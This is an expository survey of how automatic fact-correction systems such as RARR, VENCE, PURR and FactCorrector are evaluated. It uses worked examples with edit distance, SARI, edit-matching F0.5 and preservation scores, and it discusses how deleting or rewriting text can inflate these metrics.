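A program computes it by comparing longer and longer beginnings of the two strings. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of x and the first j characters of y. Reducing i characters to nothing takes i deletions, and building j characters from nothing takes j insertions, so d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j. Every other value is the smallest of three options:

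d(i, j) = min{ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }

The first option deletes a character and the second inserts one. The third pairs the two latest characters, with c = 0 if they match and c = 1 if one must replace the other.

Suppose a biography places a town in Mali, but the evidence places it in Malta. Each cell below gives the distance between the letters of "Mali" through that row and the letters of "Malta" through that column.

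| | (nothing) | M | a | l | t | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| M | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| a | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| l | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| i | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The distance is 2, the number in the bottom right corner. One way to make the change in two edits is to replace "i" with "t" and then insert "a".

Dividing the distance by the length of the original gives the fraction of the text edited, which RARR turns into a preservation score. Editor E replaces all 500 characters, but the distance would be somewhat less than 500 because it is the minimum number of edits, and some letters and spaces in the new text would match old ones by chance.

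Hamming distance is simpler. It is the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ:

H(x, y) = number of positions i where xᵢ ≠ yᵢ

Hamming distance counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ, so changing 1987 to 1978 gives a distance of 2. It suits data with a fixed number of fields, and the survey rule of changing the smallest weighted set of answers in effect minimizes a weighted Hamming distance. It works poorly for prose because inserting or deleting one character shifts everything after it. If case is ignored, "Marian" and "Ariana" differ in all six positions, although deleting the first letter and adding an "a" at the end turns one into the other. Hamming distance is undefined for "Mali" and "Malta" because their lengths differ.

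### What a count of characters misses

Inserting "not" and a space into "The drug is safe for children" adds four characters and reverses the meaning. Correcting a wrong year in the 500-character biography also changes four characters. "Children can take it without harm" means much the same as the original drug sentence but changes nearly all of it. Counting whole words doesn't help, since the reversal changes one word and the paraphrase six.

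The length of a claim also distorts the penalty for deleting it. Deleting "He is Welsh." counts as 12 characters of change, and deleting "In 1931 he won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on radio waves." counts as 70, whether or not the claims are true. The running example doesn't show this problem because its ten claims are equally long. In a real text, a penalty on characters favors deleting short doubtful claims over long ones, however important they are to the reader.

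A character count needs only the two texts, so a developer can compute it for any output. The measures that follow also need a person's correction of the same text.

### SARI

SARI comes from research on text simplification, where systems rewrite sentences in plainer language. It compares three texts: the input, the system's output and a reference, which is a version that a person wrote. The reference shows which words a system should have kept, deleted and added. In the version that Thorne and Vlachos used for factual correction, the score is

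SARI = (F1 for kept words + precision for deleted words + F1 for added words) / 3

The full score covers sequences of one to four words. The table below uses single words only, with "France is in South America" as the input and "France is in Europe" as the reference. A system scores 0 for any operation it never performs.

| Output | Kept | Deleted | Added | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France is in Europe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
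| France is in | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| France is a republic | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| France is in South America | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

SARI scores the real correction highest and the change of subject well below it, which a support score can't do. But the second-highest score goes to a broken sentence that a system could produce by deleting the last two words.

This weakness also appears on real data. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (Ryan, Naous and Xu, 2023) included a baseline that cuts the last 20% of words from every sentence. This baseline had a higher SARI than the unchanged text on 25 of 27 datasets. On a Basque dataset it scored 32.6, while a trained simplification model scored 32.8. The trained models did much better than the baseline on many other datasets, so SARI has some value, but a modest gain over the unchanged text may come only from cutting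 words blindly.

Implementations also differ. *EASSE* (2019), a widely used software package, scores deletions by F1 instead of precision, so deleting too little also lowers the score. This difference alone would raise the score for "France is a republic" from 0.49 to 0.53.

Thorne and Vlachos found that SARI had a correlation of 0.91 with human judgments of whether a system had corrected a factual error. The part of SARI that scores kept words correlated slightly better, at 0.93. BLEU, a translation score that measures how many of the output's word sequences appear in the reference, reached at most 0.45. The study had only one reference per sentence, which penalizes valid corrections with different wording. The systems tested were also built to correct sentences, so the high correlation is weak evidence of how SARI would rank a system that had learned to exploit it.

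### Matching a person's edits

Grammatical error correction uses a stricter method. Two standard tools, M2 and ERRANT, align the original with the system's output and extract a list of edits, such as "go → goes". They then compare this list with the edits a person made. An edit on both lists is a true positive (TP), an edit only the system made is a false positive (FP), and an edit only the person made is a false negative (FN).

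precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

F0.5 gives precision more weight than recall. Suppose a person made four edits. A cautious system makes two of them and nothing else, so its precision is 1.0 and its recall is 0.5. An eager system makes all four plus four more, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.0. F1, which weights the two equally, is 0.67 for both systems, but F0.5 is 0.83 for the cautious system and 0.56 for the eager one. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that precision gets more weight because the standard tests use texts by people learning English, and suggesting a wrong change to a learner is worse than missing an error.

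When applied to the biography, the method distinguishes the editors without any λ, if we use editor D's four edits as the person's list and count each changed claim as one edit.

| Editor | Matching edits / all edits | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (changes nothing) | 0/0 | Undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B (deletes four claims) | 2/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C (keeps one claim) | 2/9 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
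| D (repairs two, deletes two) | 4/4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E (changes the subject) | 0/10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| F (repairs two, deletes none) | 2/2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

B loses credit for deleting the two claims whose years it could have fixed. However, the result depends on the person's policy on unverifiable claims. If that person had left the two unverifiable claims in place, F would score 1.00 and D only 0.56. The reference now determines whether unverified claims should be kept or deleted, as λ did in the penalized score.

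Small differences in where an edit begins and ends, or in word order, can also change matching scores a lot, according to *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction* (2025). *JELV* (2025) points out that a valid correction counts as a mistake if it isn't in the reference.

### 4,000 dialogue summaries

In *Reference Matters*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2023) brought edit matching to factual correction. They objected to judging correctors by whether a factuality score rises, because a corrector could ignore the original summary and write a different, more accurate one.

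Student annotators marked the factual errors in 4,000 dialogue summaries and wrote corrected versions. The summaries came from four systems, which each summarized 500 dialogues from SAMSum and 500 from DialogSum, two collections of everyday conversations. The annotators were told to change as little as possible, to prefer substitution, and to delete only when substitution was difficult. About 42% of the summaries contained an error.

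The researchers then checked whether the corrected summaries scored higher than the originals on four automatic factuality metrics, and found that they mostly did not. The ranges below cover the two collections.

| Metric | Corrected version higher | Tie | Original higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 4% | 91–93% | 3–5% |
| DAE | 2–4% | 93–97% | 2–3% |
| QuestEval | 30–34% | 23–31% | 34–47% |
| BARTScore | 21–25% | 53–57% | 22% |

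FactCC and DAE label whole sentences as correct or incorrect, so a repair doesn't change the score unless it flips a sentence's label. The result shows that a rise in a factuality score is weak evidence of correction until someone has tested the metric on known corrections. These two metrics date from 2020 and 2021, before scores based on individual claims became common, and the result doesn't show that FActScore would fail the same test.

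Their alternative, FERRANTI, adapts ERRANT to factual errors. It aligns the original summary with each correction, merges neighboring edits, and sorts them by form (additions, replacements and deletions) and by content, such as wrong names, numbers or verbs. It then compares the system's edits with the annotator's and reports F0.5 to penalize over-correction.

One experiment compared correctors trained on the annotators' corrections with correctors trained on the collections' reference summaries, which people had written from the dialogues and which had no connection to the faulty summaries. Training on the reference summaries gave the best results on factuality metrics in most cases, but did badly on FERRANTI. Among correctors first trained on artificially corrupted summaries, the three then trained on real corrections had FERRANTI scores between 10.8 and 15.7 out of 100 for SAMSum, while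 the three trained on reference summaries scored between 2.3 and 4.6. The gap was smaller for DialogSum, with 2.3 to 8.3 against 1.7 to 4.1.

Two of these correctors, both built on the language model BART, show why precision matters. The one trained on reference summaries made slightly more of the annotators' edits (6.1% against 5.3%), but only 2% of its own edits matched theirs, compared with 20% for the other. It was writing new summaries instead of correcting the existing ones, though the new summaries may have been good, since they described the right dialogue.

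Sorting edits by form showed that FactPegasus, a rule-based system that removes or replaces names missing from the dialogue, had no matching additions or replacements on either collection and could correct errors only by deleting. Gao, Wan and colleagues note that factuality metrics alone would not have revealed this.

All the FERRANTI scores are low. The correctors used small models that are now old, but having only one reference correction per summary probably lowered the scores too. The references can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, Dave asks Sam whether Nicky is still at Sam's place, and Sam replies that she just left. In the faulty summary, Nicky left her phone at Dave's place. The annotator changed this to Nicky leaving Dave's place, which is still false. A corrector that wrote that she left Sam's place would be right, but its merged edit would match none of the annotator's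 edits.

### Minimal edits or fluent rewriting?

Researchers who study grammar correction have long disagreed about whether to reward the smallest repair or the best resulting sentence. Language models have intensified the disagreement because they tend to rewrite sentences instead of making small repairs.

Models' edits match a person's less often when the text contains few errors. Goto and colleagues tested three small open models on three English collections. The share of edits that matched a person's was 20% to 36% on text from websites, which had the fewest errors, 52% to 58% on learners' writing, and 66% to 77% on a collection whose references also include changes for fluency. If a corrector edits at the same rate however many errors there are, it makes the most unnecessary changes to text that is nearly correct. As the models that generate text become more accurate, factual correctors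 face the same problem.

Goto and colleagues' remedy is to generate eight corrections of each sentence and keep only the edits that recur often enough. For Llama-3.1-8B on the website text, this raised precision from 19.8 to 37.9 and F0.5 from 22.9 to 36.9, while recall fell from 61.5 to 33.1. On the fluency collection, it lowered F0.5 for two of the three models, so making fewer edits helps only if the reference corrections also make few edits.

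Whether a change counts as progress can depend on how precision and recall are weighted. In tests by Karpo and Chernodub, an instruction to make minimal edits raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 45.3 to 56.4 but cut its recall from 46.9 to 27.6. Its F0.5, which favors precision, rose by a point to 46.7, while its F1, which weights the two equally, would have fallen from 46.1 to 37.0.

Karpo and Chernodub also found that models edit less when they receive many sentences at once. As the number rose from one to 120, the share of sentences left untouched grew from 33.8% to 50.5% for Gemini 3.1-Pro and from 43.8% to 80.7% for Qwen3-8B. Edit-matching precision rose and recall fell. An automatic fluency score that uses no reference was highest with one sentence at a time and fell almost steadily as more were added, so it favored the opposite setting from precision. They suspect that a longer input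 spreads the model's attention too thinly for stylistic rewriting, but they did not test this explanation.

Critics of edit counting want to judge corrections by their outcome. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) trains an evaluator on whether a correction resolves the errors in the source and on which of several corrections, some minimal and some freely rewritten, is best. *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026) adds that readers can't be assumed to prefer a human-written reference to the alternative unless they have compared the two.

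*JELV* notes that reference-free scores struggle to detect over-correction, and the survey *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) says that they leave it uncertain whether the meaning is preserved. The case for minimal edits is stronger in factual correction than in grammar correction. A fluent rewrite with the same meaning may be what a writer wants when correcting grammar, but in factual correction, each rewritten sentence could introduce an error or lose an accurate detail.

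### Comparing meaning

The most direct way to check whether a revision preserves the original's meaning is to ask people. Thorne and Vlachos relied mainly on human raters, who judged 200 outputs per system. After checking that an output was intelligible and supported, the raters decided whether it improved on the original, added unrelated information, or had needed no correction. They agreed closely. On the last question, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 out of 1.

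Human judgment is too slow and expensive to guide everyday development, and even careful questions don't capture everything. When one system could not find the right channel in its evidence, it changed "Poldark aired on HBO" to "Poldark premiered on TV". The new sentence is intelligible, true and on the same subject, but a rater must still decide whether such a vague statement counts as a correction. The raters also had no option for recording that an output had lost a correct detail.

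Language models can replace some of the human work. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) has two models compare the reference with each correction that differs from it. Each model can prefer either version or call both equally valid, and people decide only when the models disagree. This method credits valid alternatives that edit matching would reject, but it doesn't catch biases that both models share, such as a preference for polished prose.

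Another option is to split the original and the revision into claims and compare the two lists. Editors B and D keep all six of the biography's supported claims, C keeps one and E keeps none. Counting repairs distinguishes B from D, since D turns two false claims into true ones and B repairs none. The comparison would count a claim as lost if an editor inserted "not", but not if the editor paraphrased it faithfully.

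This comparison inherits the errors of the model that splits the texts into claims and the model that checks them. Someone also has to decide whether "born in England" preserves "born in London". And a list of claims can leave out the links between them. If a corrector changes "she resigned and the company failed" to "she resigned because the company failed", both claims survive, but the new sentence adds a reason for her resignation.

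## How well do correctors fix errors and keep the rest?

Correctors from 2022 and 2023 could make small, useful edits, but they left many sentences unsupported. Systems from 2026 reach much higher factual precision, though some do so by rewriting the text instead of repairing it. Scores that combine support with preservation help separate repair from rewriting, but uncorrected text can also score well on them.

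### VENCE

Chen and colleagues presented VENCE in *Converge to the Truth*. It corrects a single sentence through a series of small edits, and each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a word to edit, favoring words that strongly influence a fact-checking model's verdict. If the word belongs to a name, it selects the whole name.
2. It chooses at random whether to insert, delete or replace.
3. For an insertion or replacement, a language model proposes a new word or name, using the evidence.
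4. The system accepts or rejects the new sentence.

The decision in step 4 depends on a number called the energy, which should be low:

energy = fluency cost + support cost + distance

The fluency term sums −log P over the words, where P is the probability that a language model gives each word in its context. The support term is −log of the probability that the evidence supports the sentence. The distance term is the Hamming distance from the original, so each changed word adds 1. If the fluency term stays the same, changing one word lowers the energy only if it multiplies the probability of support by more than e (about 2.7). Raising that probability from 5% to 90% lowers the support term by 2.9, which is enough to justify changing two words but not three.

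For a current sentence x and a proposed sentence x′, the probability of acceptance is

min{ 1, e^(energy(x) − energy(x′)) × g(x | x′) / g(x′ | x) }

Here g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, and the fraction adjusts for edits that are more likely to be proposed than reversed. The system sometimes accepts a worse sentence, which lets it pass through an awkward intermediate version. After 20 rounds it returns the best sentence it has accepted.

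For example, VENCE received the false sentence "One True Thing is a German film". Its first edit deleted "German", which left a vaguer but true sentence that would already have had perfect factual precision. Later edits added "drama" and "American", and by the seventh round the sentence was "One True Thing is an American film", which matches the human reference.

Chen and colleagues tested what each term in the energy contributes. SARI, scored here out of 100, compares the words kept, deleted and added with a human correction.

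| Terms in the energy | SARI | Average Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 41.2 | 3.42 |
| Support and distance | 45.0 | 2.30 |
| Support and fluency | 49.7 | 2.36 |
| Support, fluency and distance | 53.6 | 2.21 |

Adding the distance term to the other two raised SARI by 3.9 points, but the outputs were hardly any closer to the originals. The distance term therefore seems to have changed which edits the system made more than how many it made. This may be because the fluency term adds a penalty for each word, so deleting a word usually lowers the total, and the distance term counteracts this. The distance term may also have prevented a few very bad rewrites, which would have little effect on an average.

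The fluency term also limits editing, which explains why adding the distance term had so little effect. Without the fluency term, adding it cut the average distance from 3.42 to 2.30. The measured distance is also a poor guide to what the penalty does. With distance as the only term, the outputs differed from the originals by 2.08 on average, compared with 1.19 with fluency as the only term. The unchanged sentence had the lowest possible energy in the distance-only case, so the search evidently does not always find the sentence with the lowest energy.

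VENCE's improvement over earlier systems came from the words it added, not from deletion. Compared with Thorne and Vlachos's best corrector, its SARI score for added words rose from 15.5 to 34.8, while its scores for kept and deleted words changed by less than three points. Three students judged 100 outputs from each system and found that 84.0% of VENCE's sentences were supported and 74.7% corrected the original error, compared with 81.3% and 55.3% for the older system. Measuring support alone would have shown a gain of only about three points, although corrections rose by about 19.

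Both systems learned without examples of corrections. Chen and colleagues also trained a small model on human-made corrections, and it reached a SARI of 79.4.

### RARR

RARR, which Gao and colleagues also built in 2022, corrects whole passages by prompting PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters.

1. PaLM writes questions about every part of the passage. The system does this three times and combines the lists.
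2. For each question, Google Search returns five pages, and a ranking model picks the most relevant four-sentence snippet.
3. PaLM writes down the answer that the passage implies and the answer that the snippet implies, and compares them.
4. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the wrong words and rewrites the passage.
5. The system rejects the edit if it changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text.

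The limit in step 5 applies to each edit separately, so a long series of edits could still remove most of the text. In the 500-character biography, the limit would allow deleting one 50-character claim at a time but not two at once.

The comparison in step 3 protects sound statements. When Gao and colleagues removed it, PaLM revised the passage for every snippet. On answers to factual questions, the extra edits lowered the automatic score for preservation from 89.6 to 82.6 and the automatic score for attribution (the share of sentences that the cited evidence fully supports) from 54.9 to 50.6.

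RARR also revises claims one at a time and does not always update other claims that depend on them. In one passage, it correctly changed the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four, but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

Gao and colleagues score attribution and preservation separately and then combine them:

attribution = fully supported sentences / all sentences

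preservation = intent × max(1 − Levenshtein distance / length of the original, 0)

combined score = 2 × attribution × preservation / (attribution + preservation)

Intent is 1 if a human annotator judges that the revision completely preserves what the original was meant to do, and 0 otherwise. The combined score is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. An editor who replaced the passage with a retrieved article would get a full attribution score but a combined score of 0.

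The researchers tested RARR on 150 passages that PaLM wrote to answer questions from Natural Questions. They compared it with EFEC, their name for Thorne and Vlachos's corrector. The table adds a row for leaving the passages unchanged, calculated from the attribution scores published for the unedited passages.

| | Attribution | Preservation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text (calculated) | 35.4 | 100 | 52.3 |
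| EFEC | 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| RARR | 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| Human editing of 30 passages | 100 | 88 | 93.6 |

EFEC raised attribution more than RARR did, but often by dropping sentences or condensing the passage into a single sentence. For example, a two-sentence passage named the head of an Indian pay commission, gave the year it was created, and wrongly said that it reported in 2016. EFEC returned only the year of creation, which was fully supported. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and kept the rest. Gao and colleagues note that EFEC was trained on single sentences, and expect it would do much better if trained on longer examples.

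The human editors changed about 12% of the characters in their passages. RARR changed nearly as much, about 10%, but left more than half of the sentences without full support. Its main weakness was in finding the right evidence and the right words to change, and a larger editing allowance would probably not have helped much.

### Would doing nothing score as well?

The published results don't include scores for unchanged text. Calculating them for Gao and colleagues' three collections shows how much of each combined score came from correction.

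| Source of passages | Unchanged text (calculated) | EFEC | RARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 52.3 | 17.1 | 57.0 |
| Chains of reasoning | 39.4 | 7.1 | 45.9 |
| Replies in a dialogue | 23.3 | 31.9 | 41.5 |

RARR scored higher than unchanged text on all three collections, by 4.7, 6.5 and 18.2 points. On the factual questions, unchanged text would already have earned most of RARR's 57.0 points. EFEC scored lower than unchanged text on two collections but higher on the dialogues, where the original replies had very little support.

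The baseline rises as the original text improves. If 90% of a passage's sentences have support, leaving it unchanged gives a combined score of 94.7. A corrector can then get a high score while fixing almost nothing, so the gain over the unchanged text is more informative than the score.

The invented biography shows another problem with the harmonic mean. The next table uses factual precision instead of attribution, and every editor except E is assumed to have preserved the intent.

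| Editor | Precision | Preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (changes nothing) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| B (deletes four claims) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| C (keeps one claim) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| D (repairs two, deletes two) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| E (changes the subject) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| F (repairs two, deletes none) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The score ranks the two editors who repaired the years highest and heavily penalizes C and E. But A and B tie, although A leaves two known errors in the text and B removes them. They tie because, when claims are equally long, deleting every unsupported claim swaps the values for precision and preservation, which leaves their harmonic mean unchanged.

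Deleting only two of the four unsupported claims gives a precision of 0.75 and a preservation of 0.80, for a score of 0.77. This partial correction scores higher than both A and B because the harmonic mean favors balanced values. A reader who wanted no unsupported claims would prefer B, and one who wanted the full text with warnings might prefer A, but neither has an obvious reason to prefer the partial correction.

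Gao and colleagues acknowledge that attribution and preservation may deserve different weights in different applications. They also checked whether the revised passages were still useful by having PaLM use them to answer questions. PaLM extracted the right short answer about 5% more often from RARR's revised passages than from the originals. For the chains of reasoning, every corrector reduced the accuracy of the final yes-or-no answers, by up to 2.6%. This kind of test can detect the loss of a detail only if the question depends on it.

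### Training a corrector on damaged text

*PURR* (Chen, Pasupat and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that takes much less computation than prompting a large model. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarize evidence from the web, then insert errors such as wrong dates, names and roles. They trained a small model to turn about 6,000 damaged summaries back into the clean ones. Since the clean summaries contained the right details, the model learned to repair errors rather than delete them.

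PURR took about two seconds to edit a statement, against about 40 for RARR, and its training data cost less than $300 to make. On the Natural Questions passages, PURR raised automatically measured attribution from 44.8 to 59.8 and preserved 91.0% of the text by edit distance. Its combined score was 72.2. RARR scored 67.2, and unchanged text would score about 62 by the same calculation as before.

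These figures leave out the human judgment of intent, which lowers EFEC's score from 48.5 to 17.1. Without that judgment, EFEC scores slightly higher than RARR on the dialogue replies, 42.7 to 42.2. Edit distance alone gives partial credit for the words that survive, even if the passage no longer serves its purpose.

Chen and colleagues therefore also sorted individual edits. They called an edit "huge" if it preserved less than half of the text, and "good" if it raised attribution by more than 0.3 while preserving more than 70% of the text. If we apply this rule with precision instead of attribution, editor D's revision of the biography is good and B's is not. PURR almost never made huge edits, and it never damaged a passage that started with near-perfect support.

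Most of PURR's failures came from a lack of good evidence. Among 20 passages that still had little support after editing, the questions did not cover part of the passage in 7, and the search did not find the best evidence in 9. The editor caused the failure in only 1.

### FactCorrector and VELI5

RARR's and PURR's scores are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from much weaker models. Researchers still use the same basic search, check and revise design, but newer systems usually split the text into claims and give a general-purpose model a list of what to correct. One of these, FactCorrector (Carnerero-Cano et al., ACL, July 2026), raises precision much further than its predecessors did, but its prompt has no instruction to keep edits minimal and even has one against copying the original answer.

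The same paper introduces VELI5, a set of 17,522 questions and answers for testing and training correctors. The questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The abstract describes "systematically injected factual errors and ground-truth corrections", but both parts of this description need care:

- **Errors:** Half of the answers are the forum's most popular human answers, errors included. For the other half, a language model wrote a deliberately wrong answer from scratch. One of these explains that Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, stayed anonymous by using his real name and giving interviews. There is no sound original to recover, so the smallest correct edit is often unclear.
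- **Corrections:** FactCorrector itself produced the corrections. A comparison with them would measure how closely another corrector resembles FactCorrector, including its mistakes.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compare FactCorrector with two older correctors, RAC and CRITIC. They mainly report precision before and after correction, but they also publish claim counts, so we can check for deletion. The last column below is only a rough estimate of the number of supported claims, because it multiplies average precision by the average number of claims.

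| Test and model | Corrector | Precision | Claims | Supported claims (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VELI5, Mixtral | FactCorrector | 0.70 → 0.93 | 8 → 15 | 6 → 14 |
| VELI5, Llama | FactCorrector | 0.78 → 0.97 | 11 → 19 | 9 → 18 |
| Biographies, Granite | FactCorrector | 0.72 → 0.90 | 18 → 17 | 13 → 15 |
| History answers, GPT-OSS | RAC | 0.69 → 0.77 | 18 → 12 | 12 → 9 |
| History answers, Mixtral | CRITIC | 0.84 → 0.77 | 17 → 11 | 14 → 8 |

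FactCorrector nearly doubled the length of the VELI5 answers, so its gains there did not come from shortening them. But adding supported claims can also raise precision without fixing any errors. If a corrector added seven supported claims to the average Mixtral answer and left every error in place, precision would rise from 0.70 to about 0.84, more than half of the reported gain. In one published example, FactCorrector replaced a three-sentence answer about rainbows with a long paragraph that includes the degree of polarization and the angle of reflection. The new text may well be useful, but it goes beyond correcting the original answer.

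RAC's result on the history answers looks much more like the deletion loophole. With GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, RAC raised precision more than any other corrector, but the number of supported claims seems to have fallen by about a quarter. Two measures of coverage in the same paper rose slightly, so the lost claims may have been minor or repetitive. CRITIC also lost many claims, and its precision fell.

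As a simple baseline, the researchers asked each model to write a corrected answer from its own knowledge, without evidence and without copying the original. On VELI5, this baseline reached a precision of 0.95 with Llama and 0.94 with Granite, compared with 0.97 and 0.93 for FactCorrector. In the paper's significance tests, FactCorrector had a clear advantage over the baseline with only one of the four models. If writing a new answer does almost as well as correcting the old one, high precision on VELI5 is weak evidence of skill at correction.

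The final scores also come from the same fact-checking component, running on the same model, that decides which revisions FactCorrector keeps. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* warns that a model that both writes and checks a text can repeat its own biases. An independent checker might still find large gains, but probably not exactly the same ones.

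### What FactCorrector does to true claims

Two smaller tests in the same paper measure preservation more directly. In the first, people examined 30 VELI5 answers claim by claim. FactCorrector corrected 67.4% of the incorrect claims. It fully preserved 60.9% of the correct ones, partly preserved 9.2%, and lost 27.7%. The answers averaged 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones, so FactCorrector fixed roughly 1.6 errors per answer and lost about 1.2 correct claims. The sample is small and the results varied widely between answers, but comparing precision before and after correction would not have revealed this loss.

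The second test used 100 short claims that were already true, each paired with one passage that supported it and one that contradicted it. A corrector should have left every claim unchanged. Another model judged whether each output kept the original meaning. With the four main models, FactCorrector preserved the meaning of 60% to 87% of the claims, and RAC preserved 73% to 89%. Writing a new answer from the model's own knowledge preserved only 17% to 37%, although this method had scored well on VELI5.

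FactCorrector's instructions may explain some of its unnecessary changes. They require the model to reflect contradictory evidence, and one example turns "George has three siblings" into "Either George has three siblings, or George has four siblings". If misinformation contradicted a true claim, this approach would make the correct statement uncertain.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also trained a smaller model on VELI5 to correct a text in a single step. It raised precision on VELI5, but its average gain on biographies was close to zero. The training may have taught it to improve answers like those in VELI5 more than to correct errors in general.

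### Correcting text that is already accurate

The history answers were hard to improve because most of their claims were already supported. *RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) had reported the same problem with biographies that GPT-3.5 wrote using retrieved documents. The uncorrected biographies had a FActScore of 93.4. RARR lowered it to 85.5 and CRITIC to 92.0, while RAC raised it to 93.7. Biographies written without retrieved documents started at 78.9, and all three correctors raised that score.

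RAC's own design shows why the starting point matters. It can either try to correct every claim or first check which claims are false and correct only those. With Llama 2, the better choice depended on the biography:

| | Uncorrected | Correct every claim | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without documents | 48.7 | 79.8 | 50.4 |
| Written with documents | 90.2 | 81.4 | 90.7 |

Checking first protected accurate text but missed most of the errors in poor text.

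Li and Flanigan report no claim counts, lengths or preservation scores, so deletion may have raised their FActScores. Two details make deletion less likely to be the main explanation. RAC keeps claims that the documents don't mention, and removing those claims gave worse results in early experiments. Li and Flanigan also compared some outputs by hand and found that RARR tended to lose information that RAC kept.

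*Rewrite, Then Veto* (November 2026) tested error correction on scanned historical documents. It gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the exact location of every error and asked it to replace only those words. The corrected text had about twice the error rate of the uncorrected text, 0.0562 against 0.0275. The same model did better when it rewrote the whole passage and a program then reversed every edit that did not touch a real error. This also worked better than rewriting without the reversal step.

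RARR rejects edits that are too large, whereas this program rejects edits that are in the wrong place. Location is a better test of whether an edit was necessary, but using it requires knowing where the errors are. *CLFEC* marks the start and end of each error in Chinese professional writing, so evaluators can similarly identify changes to correct text.

Errors remain difficult to find outside such tests. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) used 147 real errors that could be fixed by replacing words, all taken from published correction articles. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 16.9% for finding the wrong words, while the best result on artificial errors was 52%. Newer models may do better, but the gap is a reason to doubt that success on artificial errors, such as those in VELI5, carries over to real ones.

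### Retracting or correcting?

Some recent systems let a model choose explicitly between removing a doubtful claim and repairing it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect likely false claims from the internal activity of Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model. When a classifier flags a claim, the model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Separate classifiers judge retractions and corrections, because only a correction must supply a true replacement. The training reward also depends on whether the response is readable and on topic, which discourages empty or unrelated replies.

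The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Prasad and colleagues divide this reduction into three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the response while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the response more accurate.
- 13 points came from resolving the flagged claims themselves.

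Most of the improvement therefore came from changing what the model wrote next, which a corrector that receives a finished text cannot do. The 58% figure also combines retractions and corrections, so a model that mostly retracted its doubtful claims could achieve the same reduction as one that mostly corrected them, though the reader would learn less. Separate counts of successful retractions and corrections, along with the number of supported claims in the final response, would show which had happened.

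## When is deletion the right correction, and what does it cost the reader?

Deletion is warranted when the evidence contains no replacement and the claim is too doubtful to keep. Trivial deletion removes a claim that was sound or that the corrector could have repaired. In the ten-claim biography, editor B trivially deletes the two claims with wrong years, since the evidence gives the right years. Editor D deletes the two claims without evidence, which may be warranted, depending on how likely they are to be true and how much harm they would do if false.

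Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factual Consistency in Abstractive Summarization with Sentence Structure Pruning*, tried to correct 100 machine-written news summaries by hand to estimate how often correction needs deletion. Replacing only names and similar details fully corrected 21% of them. When they could also cut phrases, the figure rose to 60%. One summary from the same collection says that art worth more than 100,000 went to a County Durham museum. The article names the Victoria and Albert Museum as the recipient, so a corrector can replace the museum. But the article never mentions the art's value, so the corrector has to cut that phrase. The comparison probably overstates the need for deletion, because a free rewrite can repair more errors than swapping names can.

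### A threshold for keeping a claim

Suppose a true claim is worth v to the reader, a false one does harm h, and a deleted one counts as zero. If the claim has a probability p of being true, keeping it has an expected value of

p · v − (1 − p) · h

This is positive exactly when

p > h / (v + h)

With v = 1 and h = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so a corrector should keep claims that are more than 75% likely to be true. For a low-stakes text, such as a list of pub quiz ideas that someone will check anyway, h might be 0.25. The threshold then falls to 0.20, so some claims that are probably false are still worth keeping. The table applies both values of h to the earlier five-claim text, treating each probability as the chance that the claim is true.

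| Chance of being true | Value of keeping it, h = 3 | Value of keeping it, h = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | −1.40 | 0.25 |

The best text keeps three claims at h = 3 and all five at h = 0.25. Factual precision would be highest with only one claim in either case, because its threshold for deletion is the average of the remaining claims, which rises with each deletion. A threshold based on stakes is fixed, so deletion stops once all the remaining claims meet it.

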